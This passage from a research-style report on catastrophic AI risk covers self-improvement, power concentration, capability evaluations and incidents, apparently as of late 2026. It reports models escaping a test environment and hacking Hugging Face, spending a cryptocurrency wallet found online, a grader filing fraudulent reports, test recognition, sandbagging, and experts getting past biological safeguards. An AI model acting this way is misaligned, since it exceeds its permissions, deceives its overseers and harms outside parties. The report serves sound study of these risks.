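A made-up example shows how this would shorten the time to respond. Suppose building a successor takes 12 months and each new model halves the time needed for the next. The gaps would be 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the total would never pass 24 months, however many generations followed. A four-month safety test would fit into the first gap, but by the third, a newer model would be ready before the test on the old one had finished. Legislators and hospitals, which move more slowly than testers, would fall behind sooner. The other routes would speed up too, since attackers would get better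 tools sooner and the leading company could pull further ahead.

If four of the original 12 months go on experiments that no amount of intelligence can speed up, and only the other eight halve each time, the gaps become 12, 8, 6 and 5 months, and never fall below four. This is roughly what critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet have in mind. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), they think diminishing returns or basic constraints would stop AI from racing beyond human understanding and control. The Safety Report mentions one such constraint, the long wait to learn whether a new training method improved a model.

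*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: AI can assist research, better AI can reinforce that assistance, and the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. Evidence for the first does not establish the others. AI has clearly assisted research; for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improved algorithms and some of the computing infrastructure that AI development relies on. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is some evidence that the assistance is growing, although it rests partly on a guess about the cause. Nobody has shown a research process that sustains itself without people.

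### Concentration of power and the narrow corridor

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants can also be dangerous if the owner wants to rule over others. Solving misalignment would not remove this risk and might increase it.

A ruler normally depends on many officials, who can refuse an order or apply a harsh rule gently. If AI agents replace them, decisions pass to the few people who direct the system, cheap surveillance helps those people find their opponents, and eventually nobody is able to remove them. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) call the centralisation of control perhaps the most important way AI-run administration could harm people. They argue that it follows naturally if AI is controllable and nobody deliberately builds in ways for others to have a say. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that matches or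 exceeds people at all decision-making tasks.

The replacement of officials who have real discretion with AI is still a prediction, but its beginnings are visible. When Bullock and colleagues wrote, American agencies had listed more than 1,000 uses of AI, but nearly all of these gathered data or advised an official. None were agents that could handle varied and complex work on their own. Some older software already acts without an official's judgement. The US tax authority uses a program that automatically opens audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, mainly because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules to handle. The burden of these audits has fallen disproportionately on Black single mothers.

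A few people inside a company might also gain power secretly. Someone with access to a model's training could plant a hidden objective, so that a system used by millions served that person's interests. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives in experiments. According to the Safety Report, nobody has established whether this would work in practice, and some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it.

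Bullock and colleagues think AI could also make the state too weak. They take their framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society keep each other in check. The "despotic Leviathan" on one side of the corridor is a state strong enough to crush society, and the "absent Leviathan" on the other can't keep order or protect anyone's rights. New technology can push a country towards either side. Factory work, for example, brought people together in ways that made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, and some research credits it with helping democracy develop.

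AI could push states towards despotism by making it cheaper to watch people and enforce every rule. Human drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign when a junction is empty, and the police mostly let it go. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from them, and in 2022 the company had to recall it because a regulator could see every rolling stop the software made. If the whole of the law were enforced this strictly on people, it would feel very different from the legal system they know. Bullock and colleagues point out that strict enforcement might also force legislators to repeal bad rules that survive only because nobody enforces them.

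If private groups adopt powerful AI faster than the state does, the state would gradually become too weak to enforce its laws. These groups could hide money in complex financial structures, create convincing false identities or coordinate an insurgency, while billions of AI agents generated more activity than any government agency could monitor.

An argument that allows for both tyranny and collapse is hard to refute, since almost any bad outcome fits it. It is more useful as a guide to which danger to watch for. Tyranny deserves more attention where police forces and tax offices are automating faster than journalists, courts and opposition parties, and collapse deserves more where criminals are well ahead of the police. Both could also occur in one country, if the state is very strong against ordinary citizens but weak against organised groups.

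### Gradual disempowerment

Most people could lose power even if nobody plans to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that step-by-step improvements in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe without a sudden leap in ability or a hostile system. Economies and governments serve people partly because voters and laws require them to, and partly because they depend on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues say that both kinds of control weaken as AI takes over the work.

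In one scenario, employers replace workers with AI because it does their jobs more cheaply. Governments come to depend on automated companies for revenue and on automated offices to operate. Citizens still vote, but their strikes and protests no longer cause much disruption, and institutions begin to drift away from what citizens want. In Chin's version, people end up unable to afford basic necessities and have lost their autonomy. Competition could drive each step even if hardly anyone liked the outcome.

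Voting could go the same way. Researchers have experimented with "digital twins", models that predict how a particular citizen would vote. Bullock and colleagues suggest that it seems reasonable to let a twin that is right in 99% of cases stand in for someone who lacks the time or knowledge to take part. Such a twin would still get about one question in 100 wrong. If a company's update tilted millions of twins the same way on that question, the result could change without any individual voter noticing much. Bullock and colleagues themselves ask whether citizens would keep control of such representatives and how delegating would affect human dignity.

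Evidence for the first step is partial. The Safety Report cites several studies that found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while research in the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure and overall employment. Economists disagree about whether new kinds of work will replace the old ones. The political steps are inferences and open to reasonable doubt. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work but have a good deal of influence, so losing economic importance doesn't automatically mean losing political power. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers and officials who are still human.

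Although this route might kill nobody, it fits the broader definitions of existential risk.

### One event or many

Gradual disempowerment is hard to fit into the usual picture of a catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis. In that picture, an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, leads to human extinction or irreversible decline. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

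Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have ruined public debate, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. A world without these problems might have repaired the grids and recovered. Instead, markets crash in the blackout, people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what is happening, and regional conflicts grow into wars that governments are too disorganised to stop.

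Under the decisive hypothesis, a single system causes damage almost everywhere at once. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary systems each damage their own part of society, and the harms strengthen one another over time. People who worry about bias, disinformation and surveillance may therefore be worried about the same catastrophe as people who worry about extinction.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis becomes global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but not that the damage would be permanent, because the world economy recovered. Chin's precedent for gradual loss of control, the Flash Crash of May 2010, has the same limitation. Automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American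 share prices, but the market rebounded within half an hour.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. In the 2040 scenario, losing 40% of jobs would require much more capable AI than existed when Kasirzadeh wrote. The criticism applies less to convincing fakes and mass surveillance, which would not require such advances and could go on doing damage even if progress stopped.

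The two kinds of danger call for different defences. To prevent a decisive event, Kasirzadeh suggests central controls on the most advanced AI, comparable to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulating harm, she wants many separate bodies to monitor their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators look for trouble building up across banks. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so a regulator who set up such a network today would not know which findings should cause alarm.

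## What do tests of AI models show?

Most of these routes require AI systems to have particular skills, and researchers can test for those skills before a disaster happens. These tests are called capability evaluations. AI companies evaluate their own models, and outside bodies such as METR also run evaluations. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, was its first public account of the trends it had observed.

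### How an evaluation works

Many hacking tests use a format called capture the flag. Testers build a computer system with a weakness and hide a short piece of text, the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness can read it. The model passes if it returns the right text, so a simple program can mark the answer. AISI usually gives a model ten attempts at each task and reports how often it succeeds. It also grades tasks by the experience a person would need, from less than a year for an "apprentice" task to more than ten years for an "expert" one.

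A language model by itself only produces text, so testers add a "scaffold", software that lets the model run commands and work through many steps. They also set a budget of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Both choices affect the result. When AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed with the old scaffold.

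In capture-the-flag hacking tests, passing is stronger evidence of a skill than failing is of its absence. A model that finds the flag has the skill, unless it cheated, but one that fails might have succeeded with better supporting software or a larger budget, and a determined attacker may pay for both.

### Hacking skills

In late 2023 the models AISI tested succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks less than 9% of the time. Two years later the best models succeeded half the time. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

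A success rate depends on which tasks the testers chose, so AISI also estimates time horizons, a measure that METR developed. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the hacking tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then worked out the length of task at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes of an expert's time.

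In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that by February the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one. Starting from 16 minutes, in two years it would reach just over two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

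Other researchers have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models against ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also calculated a rate for software engineering from METR's data.

| Estimate | Skill | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
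| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 2023 to 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's data, AISI's calculation | Software engineering | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The estimated doubling time depends a good deal on the starting date. Every estimate that starts around late 2024, when "reasoning" models that work through a problem step by step before answering appeared, gives a shorter doubling time than those that start earlier. The agreement between these faster estimates is reassuring about the trend but is weaker support for the method, since all three groups used METR's approach. AISI checked whether its own result depended on one model by leaving each out in turn,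 and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

A bigger difficulty is that the tests have too few hard tasks. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six. AISI could calculate a horizon only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which it considers a low limit. METR had the same problem with software tasks. It put the 50% horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both beat AISI's faster trend, but the tests could not show by how much, or whether the trend had changed.

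### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations so they could repair weaknesses in their own software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports an outside test in which the model succeeded at 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

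AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a "cyber range", a simulated network for the model to attack. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With so few attempts, the results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

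Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. A month later AISI reported that a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6. A test result can therefore go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

These ranges are easier to attack than a real company's network because the model started with access, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it was inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

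Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), two months after the launch. It separated two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and exploiting it. Exploiting a flaw means writing something that uses it to crash a program or take it over.

The evidence of a jump in exploitation ability is strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who argued that the two models were about equal often relied on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

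The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models with the same funding might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a code library for transferring data, which its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. In other projects its reports were more reliable than those of earlier models, which saves people time. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not mere "hype", and that if they became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster.

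### Biology and the safeguards of 2025

AISI gave models and people with doctorates the same questions about laboratory work that had gone wrong. The experts scored about 44% on the biology questions, and by late 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than that. In another study, people without scientific training wrote instructions for a difficult virology procedure, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20 in every 100 people had succeeded with the internet alone, about 54 in 100 would have succeeded with the model.

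Making a weapon takes much more than good instructions, and how much AI models help beginners with the practical work is disputed. AISI says that in its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model to help, and those who used it more did better. It has not published the figures, and the heavier users may have done better because they were more persistent.

After results like these, several developers could no longer argue in 2025 that their models were safe in this respect because they knew too little to help anyone. The Safety Report records that these developers added safeguards without proof that the danger was real, including extra software that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. Amodei says that Anthropic adopted strong biological safeguards because of "concerning results" in its own trials of how much AI helps people. In a statement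 that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he writes that the company has also blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. He concedes that the filters also block a significant number of legitimate requests, enough that biologists joke about them.

AISI's experts got around the safeguards of every system they tested. They needed ten minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Models with public weights are even less protected, because users can remove their safeguards. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. If biology follows a similar pattern, a company's safeguards delay wider access to a dangerous skill by months. Governments could use those months to prepare,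 but a longer delay would need another kind of barrier.

### AI that does AI research

Tests of research skill matter because of the possibility of recursive self-improvement, and the best evidence on this skill comes from inside the companies. The simplest measure is the amount of code engineers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code, not their value.

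In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. The rise is so steep that moderate errors in the ratings would not erase it, but the exact share deserves little weight.

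METR had more evidence for its estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews with key staff. They compared the growth of an index of test scores before and after October 2025, including scores from models that Anthropic had not released. Growth was 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

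Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where some estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If an engineer spends half the week writing code and AI makes that half 12 times as fast, the whole week's work goes about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

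The index may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look better. METR also thought the estimate could turn out too low if AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

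OpenAI published richer data on itself two weeks later. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that on a similar measure OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, although many employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. The results may differ because the companies do or because their measures do. Both support the view that AI now helps a great deal with AI research. METR's interviewees said most of the speed-up came from AI assistance, not from work that AI did alone.

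### From a test score to real harm

A high score shows that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test. Whether anyone will use it to cause harm also depends on who has access, what they want, how well they can use it and who is defending the target. Criminals already use AI in real attacks, but a success rate on AISI's tasks can't be converted into a number of attacks or victims.

Some tests don't measure the skill they seem to. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which makes a pass weaker evidence of ability. A model that solves a task through an unintended shortcut may lack the skill the task was meant to test, though a talent for finding shortcuts could itself be worrying.

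Safety tests have a similar problem. In November, Anthropic recommended ways to choose measures that capture the behaviour developers want to prevent, a property researchers call construct validity. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes the company's example of questions about suicide. A model that refuses all of them gets a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, even though it never tells people who need help where to find it.

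According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently elsewhere. It matters less when a model demonstrates a skill, since knowing about the test would not give it an ability it lacked. However, a model could hide a skill by deliberately performing poorly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can sandbag when testers tell them to, but by the end of 2025 it had not caught one doing so of its own accord. In December 2026 AISI reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

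### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers have to judge from all this evidence whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does this for the company's models up to July. On misalignment, it argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and general misalignment which nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser problems. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

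In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Evidence that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

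The argument that a model is safe because it can't yet do much damage weakens as models improve, and in the hacking and software tests their abilities have been doubling every few months. Safeguards or good alignment could keep working on more capable models, but METR found those parts of the case unconvincing. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

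Experience with a model after its release can supplement the tests. METR reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), and its confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. Companies use their newest models internally before release, so this evidence arrives after the models have begun to help with research.

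## What harm has AI already done?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment during a set of hacking tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models evaded the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

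Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had hacked it, and OpenAI admitted responsibility the following week, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. An OpenAI security engineer later told a conference that staff had not known about the breakout until Hugging Face's announcement (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Warning signs had appeared weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and asked METR and Redwood Research for an outside assessment (OpenAI, 2026).

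Anthropic then reported three cases in which its models had hacked outside companies during tests, and Meta reported a similar one. Both companies blamed the same contractor, Irregular, which had wrongly given the models internet access, so for some purposes the four cases count as one mistake. The Hugging Face breach is more worrying because nobody had given those models internet access.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

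By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its models misbehaving, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical". In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. In the other, a model that was looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. On 26 June a third model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found online. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, but it went ahead and later described the money as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

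Many of the other cases were minor. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that none of the six cases OpenAI published in September had significant consequences. Such cases matter mainly for what they suggest about training. In the most recent one, from 6 October, an automated grader (a model that marks other models' work) tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation. Bengio argued in a September essay that OpenAI's graders had probably rewarded cheating they failed to notice, which would make cheating more likely in future.

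The count of nineteen is a poor measure of how often this happens. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that its reports do not reflect the frequency of misalignment, and one of the September cases covered 27 separate instances. OpenAI also decides what to publish. It did not disclose that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki, and later explained that the episode was similar to ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Outside researchers found at least 12 more affected websites, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). But OpenAI's new rules let it publish cases in which nobody was harmed, so the total could rise even if its models behaved better.

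### Attacks by people using AI

Criminals' use of AI affects far more people, but the figures are harder to interpret. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gave no number. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers have combined hacking software written to test clients' defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The centre said that attackers had exploited only familiar weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI makes the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

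The centre's annual figures are a weak baseline. In the year to 31 August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of attacks and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The year before, it handled 429 incidents and classed nearly half as nationally significant, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). On those figures, serious attacks fell by more than half just before the rise began, though a change in how the centre classifies incidents could also explain the drop.

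Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, requires companies to report breaches of personal data. In October it released early monthly figures for unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"). The daily rates here are those figures divided by the number of days they cover.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Number of victims not yet known |
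|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 197 |

October's daily rate of reports was nearly eight times the 6.7 a day that a month with 200 reports would average, and about nine times the actual rate in spring. Most of the rise came between September and October, when the rate increased fivefold.

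Some of that increase probably comes from how companies report breaches. If a contractor loses a client's data, both may report the same event, and an attack on one supplier can produce dozens of reports. The technology site ASCII.jp counted 85 disclosures by listed companies and their subsidiaries in the first full week of November (*今年は情報流出が多すぎた！*, "Too many leaks this year!", 2026). A breach at one email service accounted for 56 of them, and the next week's total was 14. Companies also have to report a breach within days of discovering it, whenever it happened. News of other firms' breaches may have led some companies to check their systems and find older intrusions.

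A separate count by MM Research Institute, a market research firm, recorded 193 incidents in October, about 2.4 times as many as in September, according to TRT Haber's Turkish account of *Financial Times* reporting. The regulator's daily rate rose fivefold. The methods differ, but the two counts suggest that the increase was real and that the regulator's figures may exaggerate it.

It is uncertain how much of this AI caused, because the regulator counts unauthorised access of every kind. *Double Trouble*, an English account of the data, says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The timing is some evidence of a connection, since British officials saw AI-assisted attacks increase from September, a month before Japan's sharpest rise.

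Data leaks in Japan between April and mid-October affected a cumulative total of about 260 million people, roughly twice the population, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The total counts many people more than once but leaves out breaches at financial and telecoms firms. After ransomware hit a cloud provider owned by SoftBank, 495 corporate and municipal clients lost service and a frozen-food distributor had to suspend shipments to 1,200 business partners, according to The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*.

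### Young workers

Any harm AI has done to jobs is hard to see because employers may never have hired the people affected. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring.

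The French and American findings are fairly consistent. A firm that keeps its experienced staff but hires fewer beginners will see a large change in youth hiring and almost none in its total workforce for several years. The Canadian result is harder to reconcile with them, because youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. If hiring fell 20% in exposed jobs and 15% in the others, for example, a general slowdown could explain most of the drop in exposed jobs, and AI at most a quarter of it.

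An employment gap between two groups can also overstate the number of jobs lost. Suppose 100 young people work in jobs exposed to AI and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second. The exposed group is now 18% smaller than the other (90 against 110), although everyone still has a job. The ten who moved may be worse paid or less satisfied, which is a real harm but a different one from unemployment. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career in exposed occupations, but the evidence that it has reduced employment overall is weak.

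### How far is this from a catastrophe?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reported no deaths from their models' break-ins. California's SB 53 sets the lowest threshold for a catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost it more than $260 million in direct losses, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. That is about a quarter of SB 53's financial threshold, but not all of those losses would count as property damage, and AI may have had no part in the attack.

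Malicious cyber activity of all kinds costs British organisations almost $20 billion a year. Even if AI caused all of it, and a year of attacks counted as one event, the loss would be almost a fifth of the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, and at most a tenth of the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Harm also qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths under the Delphi study's definition, or thousands under OpenAI's. The forecasting tournament's threshold is about 800 million deaths, and no recorded harm from AI is anywhere near that.

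Lost wages could meet the Delphi study's financial threshold without any dramatic event. For example, if two million people each lost $50,000 in a year, the total would be $100 billion. The Stanford, French and Canadian findings don't include an estimate of total lost wages. Deaths in war are hard to place on any of these scales because an army may use AI to help choose targets while people give the orders, so investigators have to work out what the software contributed.

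### Are small incidents evidence about large ones?

Safety engineers call an event a near-miss if it could have done serious harm but luck or a safeguard prevented it. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. If they all have the same causes, the harmless accidents give early warning of the serious ones.

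The Hugging Face breach was a near-miss for loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets three conditions for that outcome: ability, tendency and opportunity. All three were present at OpenAI at the same time, in a limited form. Before July, the evidence for ability and tendency came largely from laboratory experiments designed to look for them.

The Hugging Face hack is much weaker evidence for the later steps towards a catastrophe. The models broke in to complete a test, and there is no sign that they had any further goal. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, denies that the agent went rogue. He says it did what it was asked to do and that its way out "was to cheat, basically". That is a fair description of the motive, but an agent that will break into a company to pass a test could do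 a lot of damage on a more important task. Matt Suiche, an engineer at an AI security company, told Reuters that his firm's agents were already getting similar results without the latest models. If he is right, the skill is more common than the headlines implied.

Counting small incidents can also mislead if a few extreme events cause most of the harm. The 1918 flu pandemic killed more people than decades of ordinary flu seasons, and someone who had studied only those seasons would have badly underestimated the danger. Suppose every AI incident costs at least $1 million, and the chance that one costs more than x million dollars is 1/xᵃ. Big losses are rarer when a is larger.

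If a is 1, half of all incidents cost less than $2 million and one in 1,000 costs more than $1 billion. If a is 2, half cost less than $1.4 million and only one in a million costs more than $1 billion. Typical incidents cost about the same in both cases, but a billion-dollar loss is 1,000 times as likely in the first. A few dozen incidents with reliable costs would be enough to tell the two apart, but OpenAI's list describes cases without giving their costs. The method also works only if the largest incidents follow the same pattern as the small ones, and people disagree about whether they do.

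The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of one were 20% a year, there would still be a 64% chance of two years passing without one.

Other people find frequent small failures reassuring, because each one shows engineers what to repair. Airlines investigate near-misses for this reason, and flying has become very safe. The AI companies' response gives this view some support. OpenAI has extended its monitoring and blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and Irregular is writing new standards for safe testing.

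Repair depends on people noticing failures and acting on what they learn. OpenAI took months to notice several of its own failures. Organisations have suffered small security breaches for decades, yet the NCSC still finds attackers using well-known weaknesses. Fixing small failures may also leave the causes of large ones untouched. Personal injuries such as slips and falls have little to do with what makes a refinery explode, but BP took their falling rate as a sign that its refineries were safe, according to the independent panel chaired by James Baker. In 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers.

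OpenAI's published cases can't yet show whether its repairs have worked. Few of the 19 date from after July, as we would expect if the repairs had worked, but OpenAI may not yet have found any failures from the autumn. The four cases it published in October had all happened in June, and it didn't find three of them until August or September.

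## How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

No AI incident so far has come close to a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate the chance of one from past cases. Researchers instead ask experts, whose estimates range from almost zero to almost certain. Much of that range comes from how researchers worded the question and who chose to answer.

### The 2026 Delphi study

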